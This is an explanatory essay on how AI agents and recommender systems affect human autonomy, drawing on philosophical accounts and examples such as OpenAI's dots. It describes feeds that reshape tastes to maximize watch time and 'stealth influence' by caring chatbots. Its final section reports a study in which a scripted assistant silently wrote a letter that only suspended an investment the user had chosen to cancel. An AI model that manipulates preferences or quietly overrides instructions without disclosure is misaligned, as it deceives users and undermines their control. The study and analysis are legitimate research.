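# How machine decision-making and preference manipulation threaten human autonomy

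## Two ways a machine can affect a person's autonomy

Human autonomy is a person's effective capacity to act on beliefs, values and reasons that are in some relevant sense their own. Machines can affect it by making decisions in a person's place or by changing what the person wants. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often discuss both under the word "autonomy", but a remedy for one may do nothing about the other.

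Shopping through an AI agent is a clear example of a machine making decisions for a person. An AI assistant is a program that answers questions and drafts text on request, usually with a large language model, which is software trained on huge amounts of text to produce text. An AI agent also takes actions for its user, such as sending email or buying goods. OpenAI, the company behind the assistant ChatGPT, sells personal agents called dots. Its December 2026 announcement, *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, gives the example of a television that drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot detects the change, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves. *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026) describes a Wallet feature that lets users approve and complete purchases inside ChatGPT. According to the Chinese news report *OpenAI把主动型个人助理Dots推向ChatGPT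 Plus用户，可盯账单降价并在授权后付款* (凤凰网, 2026), the user checks the item, the total and the card each time and confirms with a face scan or fingerprint. A user who wants a kettle still decides whether to buy it, but the agent chooses which kettle and seller to present for approval, and she doesn't browse the options herself.

Suppose a man opens a video app most evenings to watch cooking lessons. A recommender system, software that predicts what users will like or click, selects the videos in his feed. Developers often train such software to maximize a reward function, a numerical score such as minutes watched. One evening the feed includes a few clips of restaurant owners quarrelling. He watches them to the end, so the system shows him more. A year later he finds the lessons dull and looks forward to the quarrels. Nobody bought anything in his name, and he picked every clip himself, but his taste has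 changed.

### Authenticity and agency

*Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2023) divides autonomy into two dimensions. *Authenticity* means that a person's beliefs, values and motives are their own, and not the product of manipulation or some other distorting influence. *Agency* means that the person can act on them, which takes real options as well as the ability to choose. A person can have one without the other. A prisoner of conscience may hold values that are his own but have almost no chance to live by them, while a cult member may be free to come and go but want only what the leader has taught her to want.

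Prunkl uses this distinction to sort the dangers of AI. Threats to authenticity include manipulation, deception and adaptive preferences, which a person has adjusted to fit the available options. Threats to agency include lost opportunities, as when a racially biased algorithm keeps patients from health care, and lost liberties, as under large-scale surveillance. She also counts paternalism as a threat to agency, along with the loss of competence that may follow when people routinely hand medical or financial decisions to software. The kettle seems to be a threat to agency, and the cooking videos a threat to authenticity.

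Philosophers have long disagreed about what makes a want someone's own. Still, Prunkl's approach implies that records of behaviour are not enough to tell whether it is. The man looks satisfied in a log of his clicks, but to learn whether the feed has manipulated him, someone would have to give him the chance to reflect and then ask whether he endorses his choices.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019) draw a similar distinction in *Online Manipulation* between two ways to affect someone's decision, changing the options and changing how the person understands them. In their example, the manager of a car dealership wants her sales team to work longer hours. She can change how the team sees its options by arguing that shoppers stay out later on summer days, so late shifts will bring more commissions. Or she can change the options by offering overtime pay. Susser and colleagues count both as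 persuasion, and as respectful, because she acts openly and leaves the decision to her staff. Neither method is wrong in itself, so a machine does not harm someone's autonomy merely by changing their options or outlook.

### Delegated and imposed decisions

A *delegated decision* is one that a person chooses to hand to a machine. Prunkl, in *Is there a trade-off between human autonomy and the ‘autonomy’ of AI*, compares it to a favour between friends. Sarah is unusually busy and asks John to do her grocery shopping, telling him to choose what he wants. Nobody forces her to ask or to eat what he brings, so she gives up hardly any autonomy. Prunkl thinks the same holds for tasks people hand to AI, as long as they do so voluntarily and know what they are agreeing to.

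An *imposed decision* is one that a machine makes, wholly or largely, on an institution's behalf about someone who did not ask for it. Prunkl's example is an automated loan decision, which can close off options, with severe consequences for the applicant's life.

A single system can do both at once. When a bank lets software score its applicants, it delegates a decision that the applicants did not choose to delegate. This complicates the principle that humans should choose which decisions to delegate, a model that Luciano Floridi and Josh Cowls call "decide-to-delegate". Prunkl points out that "humans" could mean users, operators or citizens, and that each reading leads to radically different demands on designers and governments. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, defines "loss of human agency and autonomy" to include both key decisions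 that people delegate and AI decisions that diminish human control. Treating these together may be adequate for a catalogue of risks, but Sarah can go back to doing her own shopping next week, and a rejected applicant has no comparable way out.

People can lose something by delegating a choice even when it goes well. Susser and colleagues quote the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who wants to choose the furniture for his apartment, although a decorator might do it better, because he wants the result to reflect his own taste. He feels this more strongly about his career and how to live. Few people will miss making minor choices, such as which kettle to buy.

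### Preference shaping and manipulation

*Preference shaping* is any change a machine causes in what a person wants or values, whether or not anyone intended it and whether or not it is wrong. *Manipulation* is narrower. It roughly means influence that is neither rational persuasion nor coercion and that people usually think is wrong, though its exact definition is disputed.

Many attempts to shape people's preferences are acceptable. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) gives the example of public health, where practitioners regard the wish to smoke as partly caused by misinformation and addiction, and so consider it legitimate to try to change it. The paper also holds that no design is neutral, because every design enables some actions and constrains others, which over time shapes what people want. If that is right, machines cannot leave preferences untouched, and the remaining questions are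 which changes are wrong and who is responsible for them.

### Where the pathways cross

It is tempting to pair machines that decide with agency, and machines that change preferences with authenticity. The pairing holds only roughly.

In the grocery story, John buys either what he likes best or what he thinks Sarah might need. If he buys what he likes, Sarah's values are intact but no longer determine what is in her kitchen. An AI agent can go wrong in the same way by following a seller's interests or the user's past preferences. For example, a woman who gave up meat last month may have an agent that still orders chicken because she bought it for ten years. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026), which examines whether users can revise a direction they gave an assistant earlier, notes that keeping the final choice to use what an AI has produced does not by itself give a user control over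 the action the AI carries out. The woman makes such a final choice when she approves the order with her fingerprint at the checkout. If she eats the chicken for long enough, she may come to want it again, and a machine that only made decisions will have changed her preference. Decisions imposed on people could also change what they want, as when someone stops wanting a house after lenders' software turns them down year after year.

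Recommender systems are the hardest to classify. The software picks the dozen videos that appear on the screen from a stock too large for anyone to look through, so it makes a decision for the viewer and sets his options. Those options then influence his tastes. Prunkl discusses recommenders under authenticity because they can exploit people's weaknesses and because preselected content can lead people to adapt their preferences, but the second mechanism works through the options people are given. Susser and colleagues meet the same difficulty in dividing options from understanding. They later concede that this division has limits, because manipulators often change a person's situation in order to interfere with the person's thinking, and one cannot analyse the person without the situation.

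It is also unclear how much the viewer has delegated. He opened the app and needs some sorting, but he did not ask for a selection that maximises minutes watched. Prunkl objects that such systems can manipulate users into spending more time on a platform than they would approve of on reflection. It seems more useful to ask how a given feed affects each dimension of autonomy than to decide which pathway it belongs to.

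The viewer's sense of being in charge is a poor guide to how much autonomy he has, because he feels in charge when he taps on every clip himself. *AI-Mediated Self* (2026), a review of research in human-computer interaction, separates material autonomy, meaning real authority to decide and the practical capacity to use it, from perceived autonomy, the subjective sense of freedom. It lists manipulation of perceived autonomy among the risks.

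### The "autonomy" of machines

In robotics, "autonomy" instead means the ability to operate for a long time without a human operator. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) builds on this definition and measures an agent's autonomy by how far its designers intended it to operate without the user's involvement. It distinguishes autonomy from an agent's "agency", the capacity to act intentionally, using a sense of intention broad enough to cover machines as well as people. Software that can change a great deal through its tools but must seek approval at every step would have high agency and low autonomy. In Prunkl's scheme, by contrast, agency belongs to the person. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* states in one heading that dots can work on their own and in another, "You're always in control". These claims need not conflict, since the first is about supervision and the second is about the user's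 authority.

Floridi and Cowls warn that "the growth in artificial autonomy may undermine the flourishing of human autonomy". Prunkl replies that the two notions resemble each other only superficially. A machine's independence at most helps it do its task, while human autonomy involves forming beliefs and values and underlies many moral and political institutions. She argues that whether an AI system distorts people's beliefs or helps them think through a hard decision depends on its design and use, not on whether anyone supervises it. Sarah lost no agency by sending John to the shop, however freely he chose. A system's effect on agency depends on the freedoms and opportunities it takes away. A lender's biased scoring rule would harm applicants just as much if a clerk pressed a button for every case.

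This shows that there is no *inherent* trade-off, which is all Prunkl claims. Unsupervised systems might still harm people more often in practice, since nobody is there to catch mistakes. Prunkl also accepts that risks to agency may become more pressing as AI spreads.

### What AI guidelines protect

Nearly all official guidelines on AI endorse human autonomy, but Prunkl found that they mean different things by it. The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group puts respect for autonomy first among its ethical principles and says it rules out "unjustified coercion, deception, or manipulation". The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development refers to a "capacity for human determination". Floridi and Cowls, in their own set of principles, want to protect "human decision-making power". The Association for Computing Machinery's code of ethics does not define the word. Prunkl interprets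 warnings about manipulation as mainly concerning authenticity, and calls for control as concerning agency.

The difference matters when somebody writes a rule or builds a product. Prunkl contrasts the passenger of a driverless car with the voters whom the political advertising firm Cambridge Analytica tried to manipulate. The passenger needs authority over most functions of the car. The voters already had full authority over their ballots but needed protection from deceptive targeting.

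*Human-controllable AI* (2025) takes the decision-power approach and assigns authority by risk. For routine work such as data entry, AI may decide alone. For e-commerce suggestions and content moderation, AI may propose but a human must supervise. For surgical robots and autonomous weapons, AI only supports a human who makes the final decision. The purpose of the rule is clear for surgery but less clear for shopping suggestions, because the supervisor is not the shopper, and the shopper already makes every final choice, with whatever tastes the suggestions have helped to form.

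*Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026), a training framework, has a single requirement called "Human Autonomy and Agency", and many of its measures concern influence. These include logging interactions where manipulation may arise, having people review outputs for manipulative effects in sensitive contexts, and framing outputs to support reflection. Even under the heading of human agency, one measure is to check whether users experience the interaction as coercive or misleading. Such measures would do little for a loan applicant whom software rejects without trying to influence him.

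*Situating Vulnerability* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) examines AI that speaks in a caring tone, remembers personal details and keeps up something like a relationship with the user. It describes two ways such AI can threaten autonomy by weakening a person's authorship of her decisions. *Stealth influence* is pressure disguised as care or expertise, such as a warm recommendation that the system gently repeats until it feels like the user's own idea. *Substitution* is a slow transfer of functions to the system through long use, in which the user stops formulating her own reasons, tolerating indecision or consulting people who might disagree.

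Both stealth influence and substitution can look like consent. Someone who has gradually outsourced her judgement may be entirely satisfied with the arrangement, so Xu and colleagues don't treat stated agreement as evidence of autonomy. They look at whether she had genuine alternatives, whether the reasons were hers, and whether she could have disagreed. To prevent stealth influence, they would bar a system from presenting its recommendation as the caring option. To prevent substitution, they would have it support the user's reasoning instead of supplying conclusions. They add that a system should never treat agreement as authorization. This rule suits a companion chatbot better than a shopping agent, whose main safeguard is the user's agreement at the checkout.

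Their two terms are also narrower than the two pathways. Substitution describes decisions that a user gradually lets a machine take over, so it doesn't include a lender's automated refusal. Stealth influence concerns how someone reaches a particular decision, but the tastes of the man with the cooking videos may have changed slowly, without any single recommendation causing the change.

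## What makes a choice a person's own

A feed influenced the man who came to prefer quarrels to cooking lessons, but so did his parents, his friends and the language he thinks in. If a want stopped being someone's own because something had influenced it, nobody would have wants of their own. An account of autonomy has to distinguish the influences that undermine self-government from those that merely play a part in it. Sarah Buss and Andrea Westlund, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), call this distinction "extremely elusive". Philosophers agree that brainwashing and addiction threaten autonomy, but they disagree about why.

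### The charge that self-sovereignty is a fantasy

Some critics think the search for what makes a choice a person's own starts from the false idea that people are autonomous only if they stand outside every external influence. In a 1990 interview, the philosopher and psychoanalyst Cornelius Castoriadis called this idea "a philosophical fantasy" and described autonomy as an ongoing process.

*How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI* (Cavalli, 2026) connects this remark with two other criticisms. The psychologist Carol Gilligan and later feminist writers argued that the ideal of rational control and independence reflected a male idea of the self and left out care for others. The political theorist Michael Sandel attacked the "unencumbered self", a person who supposedly exists before any social ties. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, Natalie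 Stoljar explains that if being a woman involves valuing relationships, and being autonomous means rejecting them, women lose the social and political advantages of being called "autonomous".

Cavalli also cites experiments in which researchers at Lund University's Choice Blindness Lab asked people to pick the face they found most attractive, then handed them a photo of a different face. Most people didn't notice the switch and gave reasons for a choice they had never made. Cavalli concludes that autonomy is a process that depends on a person's surroundings and comes in degrees. He would still keep the legal norms that grew out of the older view, such as informed consent in medicine.

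The usual reply is that autonomy does not require isolation. Reath (1998), in *Normative dimensions of autonomy*, points out that people can decide on reflection to take on binding obligations or affirm their attachments to others. They can also conclude that some ties are inescapable because those ties make them who they are. Many feminist philosophers go further and hold that people could not become autonomous without parents, teachers and friends.

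This reply seems right, and it limits the force of the criticism. Cavalli writes that a recommendation algorithm and its user continuously shape each other, but that is equally true of a feed that teaches someone to cook and one that makes him give up cooking. Anyone who thinks the second feed is worse still needs a way to tell them apart. The experiment with the faces is harder to set aside, because several of the accounts below rely on what people would accept on reflection, and the experiment suggests that people can sincerely defend a choice they never made.

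### Two test cases

Two imaginary cases help show where the accounts differ. In the first, Ruth has an assistant that makes every choice for her, from her breakfast to her job, and each choice is exactly the one she would have made. She agreed to the arrangement and likes it. In the second, the man with the cooking videos has changed further. His feed has given him a wish to film quarrels of his own, and he has dropped his plan to learn to cook. He has thought about this and is wholeheartedly glad to want what he now wants. Real cases will be messier, partly because no assistant predicts anyone perfectly.

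### Endorsing one's desires

Harry Frankfurt's account, first published in 1971, begins from the fact that people have desires about their desires. In *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, Sider defines a *first-order desire* as a desire to do a certain thing, and a person's *will* as the desire that succeeds in producing action. A *second-order desire* is a desire to have some first-order desire. A *second-order volition* is a stronger kind of desire, in which a person wants a particular desire to be their will.

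*Frankfurt's Theory* illustrates the difference with Frankfurt's example of a psychologist who treats drug addicts. She might want to feel the craving for drugs in order to understand it, without wanting to act on it. She would then have a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

For Frankfurt, people govern themselves when they act on the desire they want to act on and identify with it wholeheartedly. An addict who hates his craving but takes the drug anyway fails this test, while one who has no objection to his craving passes, even if he could not have resisted it.

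Gerald Dworkin also asks whether people identify with their motives on reflection, but he adds a condition of *procedural independence*, which requires that nobody has manipulated the reflection itself. John Christman, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003), notes that this condition doesn't limit what people may want. Someone can be procedurally independent and still choose to live by another person's wishes.

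Neither philosopher has much reason to object to Ruth's arrangement, because she endorses her wants, including her wish to delegate. Danaher (2019), in *The Ethics of Algorithmic Outsourcing in Everyday Life*, considers tools that help people act on their higher-order preferences and asks, "what's the problem?" But an assistant that does exactly what Ruth would have done will also copy her lapses. If she would have ordered cigarettes while wishing that she didn't want them, the assistant will order them too. Frankfurt could object to that order, but he would have the same complaint if Ruth had placed it herself. Danaher suspects that real tools often have this fault, because their makers tune them to people's "lower order instincts".

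Frankfurt has no objection to the viewer's case either. Buss and Westlund explain that on accounts like his, neither the origin nor the content of a person's higher-order attitudes matters. The viewer wants to be moved by his taste for quarrels, so that taste is his own, regardless of the feed's role in producing it. Dworkin can object, but only if the feed interfered with the viewer's reflection as well as his tastes.

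The best-known difficulty is a regress. If a feed can make someone want something, it can presumably also make him approve of wanting it, so the approval needs checking too. We could check it against a third-order attitude, but that attitude would need checking in turn. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy*, Frankfurt first answered that a "decisive" commitment can end the regress. He later appealed to *satisfaction* with one's motives, meaning an absence of "restlessness or resistance" to them.

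Satisfaction stops the regress because it is not a further judgement that itself needs endorsing. But it makes the viewer's case more troubling, since a feed can produce satisfaction too. Frankfurt's critics imagine a hypnotist who implants a desire together with whatever endorsement the theory requires. The victim passes Frankfurt's test, yet hardly anyone would say she governs herself. Dworkin's extra condition excludes the hypnotist, but since parents and teachers also change how people reflect, he has to explain which influences corrupt reflection and which improve it.

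### Accepting how a desire arose

Christman bases his own theory on a desire's history. In 1991 he asked whether the person had resisted the desire's development while attending to that process, or would have resisted if she had attended to it. His 2009 version replaces resistance with *alienation*. A desire is authentic if and only if the person would not be alienated from it were she to reflect critically on the processes that led to it. Being alienated means judging the desire negatively or reacting to it with negative emotion. The reflection must be free of distorting factors, and the person must be competent, which includes being able to think rationally and control herself.

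This is a weaker requirement than approval. Christman points out that he doesn't fully approve of every trait he is responsible for, and that he doesn't lose his autonomy by being imperfect. His test also meets the objection that nobody can step back from their native language, body or culture, because it doesn't require people to be able to change such things. They lack autonomy with respect to one of them only if, on reflection, they experience it as an external burden and cannot change it.

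Ruth passes Christman's test, because her wants developed in the ordinary way and nothing suggests that she would be troubled by how they formed. Christman distinguishes autonomy, which concerns the desires that move people to act, from freedom, which concerns their ability to act on those desires. As long as Ruth stays competent, he has no grounds to object, whoever places the orders.

The viewer is glad of what he wants, but Christman also asks how he would feel about the way he came to want it, and that could go either way. Suppose he learns that a company trained its software to maximize minutes watched, and that it showed him more quarrels because he had watched the first few to the end. He may not mind, since people acquire plenty of good tastes through accident or somebody else's greed, and then the taste is his own. But if he feels used and comes to dislike the taste, it is not his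 own, however much he enjoyed it before.

One could also argue that the feed distorts his reflection. He usually can't change its pattern or see what it has left out, so he is comparing quarrels with alternatives that the same software selected. If that counts as distortion, his shrug doesn't show whether the choice is his own until he has looked outside the feed.

Paul Benson objects that Christman's test fails to detect some deep influences. He describes an eighteen-year-old student who excels at her work and has many friends, but regularly feels bad about herself because she lacks "the right look". She spends a great deal of time and money on her hair and body. According to Stoljar, Benson argues that such norms can be so ingrained that the student would not have resisted them even if she had noticed herself adopting them. Someone who watches a feed for long enough might similarly come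 to judge it by standards he learned from it.

Benson was criticising the 1991 version of Christman's theory. The later version does a little better, since someone who has come to agree with a norm may still feel disgust at how she acquired it. But some people will feel no such disgust. Christman could reply that their reflection must be distorted. Buss and Westlund see a danger of circularity here, because it is very difficult to distinguish reasoning that supports autonomy from reasoning that undermines it without relying on the idea of autonomy that the theory was supposed to explain.

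### Using one's abilities among real options

In 1986, Joseph Raz set out three conditions for being the author of one's own life, and Danaher quotes them in full. People must have the mental abilities to form fairly complex intentions and plan how to carry them out. They must have adequate options. They must also be independent, meaning free from coercion and manipulation by others. To illustrate the second condition, Raz imagines a woman hounded by a wild animal on a desert island. She may think clearly, but she has too few options to be autonomous.

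Raz also says that the autonomous person "must actually use these faculties to choose what life to have". Ruth has the faculties, and she used them once, when she agreed to the arrangement. That may be enough for someone who hands over only decisions about groceries, but Ruth has handed over every decision, presumably including whether to keep the assistant. So she isn't choosing her life in the way Raz requires, even though it is the life she would have chosen.

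Danaher's restatement of the test leaves this requirement out. He asks only whether people *have* the rationality to choose means to their ends, and he mostly discounts the danger to that rationality because digital assistants presuppose users with complex goals. Ruth passes his version of the test. The two versions are worded almost identically, but a company that sold a perfect assistant would have good reason to prefer Danaher's.

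The viewer's wholeheartedness does not make his choice autonomous on Raz's account, because it is not one of Raz's conditions. Raz would object if the feed had manipulated him or left him with too few options. The objection about options is weak if he can search for other videos or close the app. Danaher adds that filtering can even help, since most people would be unable to pick from ten million films in random order. Whether the viewer's choice is autonomous therefore depends on whether the feed manipulated him.

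The weak point in Raz's account is the idea of independence. Christman suggests that the term may have no fixed meaning until we know which kinds of independence self-government requires. Danaher, for example, wrote his chapter using a program that blocked distracting apps, which interfered with him but also served his autonomy. To explain why the program was harmless, Raz would have to appeal to what Danaher really wanted, and that raises again the questions Frankfurt and Christman tried to answer.

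### Social conditions and the content of wants

Thomas Hill's example of the Deferential Wife has led many feminists to think that all these tests leave something out. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, moves to a new city for his job and counts her own interests as less important than his, and she is not torn about any of it. Frankfurt would apparently have to call her autonomous, which many feminist philosophers refuse to do.

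Their alternatives take two forms, which can overlap. *Substantive* accounts limit what an autonomous person can want or value. Some exclude a preference for subservience, while others require a certain attitude to oneself. According to an essay in The Philosopher, feminists have often argued that a woman who lacks self-esteem or does not see herself as others' equal cannot be autonomous. *Socially constitutive* accounts treat decent social conditions as part of autonomy itself, not just as something that helps it develop. *The Feminist Case Against Relational Autonomy* (Khader, 2020) discusses an example from Marina Oshana in which two women come to endorse life as a submissive housewife through the same psychological process, but one of them lives in a society that offers no way out. On a socially constitutive account, the other woman is more autonomous.

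Oshana holds that an autonomous person has actual power and authority over "affairs of elemental importance to her life". A medieval serf lacked this, whether or not he minded, because his lord controlled the general and routine parts of his life. Stoljar, who had defended a substantive account in earlier work, argued in 2014 that to be autonomous, people need the freedom to go against oppressive norms without loss. Catriona Mackenzie emphasizes *normative authority*, which requires a person to regard herself as able and entitled to speak for herself. A person can sustain this attitude only if other people recognize her in the same way.

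Oshana, Stoljar and Mackenzie would judge Ruth's case differently. Oshana would object because Ruth has lost practical control over the main affairs of her life, and Oshana thinks people can lose autonomy by deliberately entering such a situation. Stoljar would have less reason to object, since no oppressive norm is at work. Mackenzie's judgement would depend on why Ruth delegates. Ruth differs importantly from the Deferential Wife because her assistant serves Ruth's own wishes rather than somebody else's. But if Ruth hands over her choices because she no longer thinks her judgement matters, Mackenzie would see a failure of autonomy, even though each choice matches what Ruth would have done.

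The viewer's wish to film quarrels doesn't subordinate him to anyone, so a substantive account gives no reason to object to it. But if a feed had taught Benson's student that her worth depends on her looks, a substantive account could deny that her wants were her own, however firmly she endorsed them. On such an account, the same software, working in the same way, would undermine her autonomy but not his. That result is strange for anyone who thinks the problem is how the feed works, but less strange for someone who cares most about what it does to people.

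The main objection to these accounts is that they are paternalistic. Autonomy is usually the reason for not overriding people's choices for their own good. Khader argues that if autonomy consists partly in good social conditions, oppressed people are by definition less autonomous than their oppressors, and so have a weaker claim to run their own lives. Outsiders who act on this view can do harm. She cites Uma Narayan's example of women who veil partly because they depend on income from a shrine, which attracts visitors only if the women look pure. Taking away the shrine in the name of their autonomy would leave them worse off.

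Oshana accepts part of this consequence and writes that "strong paternalistic intervention is sometimes needed" to preserve a person's autonomy. Stoljar resists it, saying that her view calls for giving women opportunities, not forcing women to take them. Mackenzie also resists it, saying that people's rationality, not their autonomy, protects them from coercion. Khader finds both replies ad hoc, because liberals normally oppose coercion out of respect for autonomy. She adds that coercion is sometimes the best way to create an opportunity. Clare Chambers, for instance, has defended a ban on breast implants to free women from the expectation of having large breasts.

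Khader's objection is strong against anyone who would override the student's choices, but weaker against someone who wants to regulate the company that shaped them, since a rule about feeds need not tell users how to live. Such a rule may still take away something users have come to care about, and Khader's complaint is that these accounts make that loss hard to see. Christman also reports a suggestion by Khader and McGill that the two sides disagree partly because they want different things from a concept of autonomy. Defenders of substantive accounts often want one that best expresses the need for liberation, while their opponents want one that also reflects the point of view of the people whose autonomy is in question.

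### Freedom from domination

Philip Pettit's republican theory holds that people are free only if nobody has arbitrary power to interfere with them. Danaher and others treat this condition as necessary for autonomy too. For Pettit, the absence of interference must be "robust", meaning that it would continue even if other people became less friendly. In *Freedom, Agency, and Information Technology* (2021), Rubel, Castro and Pham give the example of a woman who may vote only with her husband's permission. He gives it, but she is still unfree because he could have refused.

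Ruth may be in the same position. Her assistant has matched her wishes so far, but that doesn't protect her if its maker can change the software whenever it likes. She would then depend on the company's goodwill, as the wife depends on her husband's. Pettit's objection would no longer apply if the law, a contract or Ruth's own control of the software prevented the company from changing it at will. Danaher extends the worry to people who rely on many such tools for small decisions, and calls this "micro-domination".

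Pettit could object to the viewer's situation on similar grounds if the company has unchecked power to manipulate what he sees. But the objection would be to that power, not to the wants it has already produced. If a regulator took over the feed and stopped the manipulation, the viewer would no longer be dominated in this respect, but he would still want to film quarrels.

The theory's main gap, according to Rubel and colleagues, is that it does not consider how people come to make their choices. They imagine someone who grew up in an insular religious community whose leaders restricted information. As an adult, this person has the means to leave and nobody stands in the way, but fewer ways of living seem possible because of that upbringing. Rubel and colleagues also point out that people can have much of what autonomy requires without being secure from domination. Russia's oligarchs have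 enormous resources to do what they want, but their safety depends on staying in favour with the regime. Rubel and colleagues therefore hold that freedom requires both non-domination and autonomy.

### Where the accounts disagree

No account implies that the viewer's wants are not his own merely because a machine gave them to him. Each requires a further fact, such as how he would react to learning how those wants formed or whether the feed manipulated him. Ruth's case depends more on which theory one holds. Raz and Oshana can object without knowing anything more about her mind, and Pettit needs to know only who controls the assistant.

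| Account | Does it object to Ruth's assistant? | Does it object to the viewer's new wants? |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt | Only where it copies desires she rejects | No |
| Dworkin | Only where it copies desires she rejects | Only if the feed corrupted his reflection |
| Christman | No | Only if undistorted reflection on their history would alienate him |
| Raz | Yes, because she no longer uses her abilities to choose her life | Only if the feed manipulated him or left too few options |
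| Oshana | Yes, because she has lost practical control | No, while he controls the main affairs of his life |
| Stoljar | No | Only if they reflect oppressive norms |
| Mackenzie | Only if she no longer sees herself as entitled to decide | Only if the feed damaged his sense of that entitlement |
| Pettit | Yes, if its maker has unchecked power over it | No, though he may object to the company's power |

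## Handing decisions to a machine by choice

Few people hand over as much of their lives as Ruth does, but AI agents can now take over many everyday tasks. In December 2026, OpenAI added its agents, called dots, to its $20 plan; they were previously limited to subscribers paying $100 a month, as Forlini reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). A dot's abilities depend on which accounts its user connects. Meta says that once a user shares a goal, its rival agent, Muse, helps make a plan and then "advances the work on its own", which can include filling out forms and negotiating (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*).

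People who use these agents chose to sign up. The question is how far that choice protects their autonomy.

### The argument that delegation is harmless in itself

Prunkl's case of Sarah, who asks John to do her shopping, supports an argument with three premises and a conclusion:

1. People have agency when they can make choices and carry them out, which requires certain freedoms and meaningful options.
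2. Someone who delegates a task voluntarily and with informed consent keeps those freedoms and options.
3. Delegating to an AI system is like delegating to a friend in these respects.
4. So delegating a task to an AI system is not in itself a loss of autonomy.

The legal scholar Michal Gal describes a "choice paradox" in *Algorithms Challenge Human Autonomous Choice* (2017). Handing one's choices to an algorithm is itself a choice, so forbidding it to protect autonomy would override an autonomous decision.

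The conclusion is modest, and the second premise seems right. The third is easier to doubt, partly because of the condition about informed consent. Gal notes that users may not know which factors an algorithm considers or how much weight it gives them. Sarah can't know exactly how John decides either, but she knows him and can ask why he bought leeks. A shopper can reasonably let an agent pick her kettle without understanding its software, much as patients accept surgery without understanding the technique, but she hasn't consented to a bias towards certain sellers if nobody told her about it.

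### How much the user still decides

Delegation also comes in degrees. Danaher describes Gal's distinction between four kinds of tool. The table lists them by how much the user decides at the time, from most to least, with an invented example of each.

| Kind of tool | What the user decides | What the tool decides | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated preference | Exactly what she wants | How to get it | She names a kettle and the tool finds the cheapest seller |
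| Menu of preferences | Which of the offered options to take | Which options to offer | The tool shows her three kettles |
| Predicted preference | At most, whether to accept | What she will probably want, often judging from other people's data | The tool picks a kettle because similar customers liked it |
| Self-restraint | Her long-term aim, if the tool asks for it | Which immediate wishes to block | The tool refuses to buy a kettle while she is saving for a holiday |

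More choice at the time does not always mean more autonomy. Danaher thinks stated-preference tools obviously enhance autonomy and predicted-preference tools enhance it much less. But a self-restraint tool, which comes last in the table, may serve the plan its user cares about most. How far it supports her autonomy depends largely on whether she stated that plan or the software guessed it.

A single personal agent can be all four kinds. When a dot, one of OpenAI's agents, orders a book its user has named, it carries out a stated preference. When it finds a cheaper television and asks whether to seek a refund, it predicts that its user would like one and gives him a menu with one option. OpenAI advertises that dots "find ways to help before you ask", so prediction is central to the product. Steele (2026) reports in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* that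 users now approve each purchase, but the goal is for the agents to have more control eventually.

Some people dislike having their choices predicted, even accurately. The University at Buffalo (2026) describes a study in which people booking travel learned that their choices could be predicted, then deliberately chose trips that did not match their own stated preferences. They gave up a trip they would have liked better to feel independent, which suggests that people value choosing for themselves as well as getting what they want.

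### When circumstances force the choice

Prunkl also considers whether Sarah would still be acting autonomously in a harder version of the case, where she could not find the time to shop and had no choice but to ask John. Prunkl replies that dependence is normal. People already depend on fire, electricity and one another, and if autonomy meant independence, hardly anyone would have it. For Prunkl, the important question is whether a dependence is "legitimate and morally defensible".

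This is a good answer to anyone who thinks dependence always destroys autonomy. But then asking whether Sarah had a choice no longer settles the matter, and Prunkl doesn't say what makes a dependence legitimate.

One of Danaher's examples suggests part of an answer. Some health and car insurers offer better deals to customers who let software track their health or driving. Customers can easily refuse at first, but insurers could soon start charging them more for refusing, and the offer would then work as a threat. A driver who gives in at that point may have more free time than Sarah did, but unlike Sarah, she is dealing with a company that has made refusal expensive and benefits from her consent.

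Agents could also become hard to refuse without anyone intending it. *Consumer Agents* (2026), a law review article, argues that consumers already need help they are not getting, such as an assistant that finds and buys the best deals across many websites. If most shoppers freely chose to use one, sellers might keep their good prices for customers whose agents haggle, and people who preferred to shop for themselves would pay more.

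### Taking a decision back

Floridi and Cowls's "decide-to-delegate" model requires that people freely choose to delegate a decision and can later reverse that choice. Prunkl quotes them as wanting the autonomy of machines to be "intrinsically reversible" in case human autonomy needs protection. Reversibility seems a sensible requirement, since people may change their minds after giving permission.

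Users of current agents can withdraw some of the authority they grant. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), users define what dots may do on their own. The document also describes custom rules and a separate check before dots act. For apps connected to ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Connected apps on ChatGPT* lists permission settings from "Always ask" to "Allow all actions".

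Some permissions last longer than users might expect. Xcelcor's security guide *ChatGPT dots can now sign in to websites for you* (2026) explains that after a user approves a login, the dot stays signed in until the session expires or the user clears the cookies. According to OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT*, changing an app's permission doesn't revoke access already granted. To revoke it, the user has to disconnect the account.

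Ending an agent's authority to act doesn't undo what it has already done. A user can usually return a kettle the agent bought, but she can't unsend an email it wrote to her landlord. It would make sense to require approval more often for actions that are hard to undo, even when little money is involved.

People may also keep an arrangement because it is already in place. *Worse Than Human?* (2022) tested whether people wanted a human or an algorithm to decide, and found that they tended to stay with the default. They often preferred the algorithm, especially when it offered benefits, so people who stay with one may do so because they want it. Still, a right to reverse a decision does little for someone who never reconsiders it.

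An assistant can also fail to follow when a user changes her mind. *When History Overrides Intent* reports an experiment in which 360 people managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup and used an AI assistant to write a letter to win over other investors. After the lead investor pulled out, they all chose to withdraw and told the assistant to prepare a cancellation letter. The researcher had scripted the assistant's replies. For 60 participants, it produced a letter that only suspended the investment, without pointing out the change. Forty-five of them sent it. They rated the assistant as no more inclined to question their decision than did participants whose assistant had obeyed.

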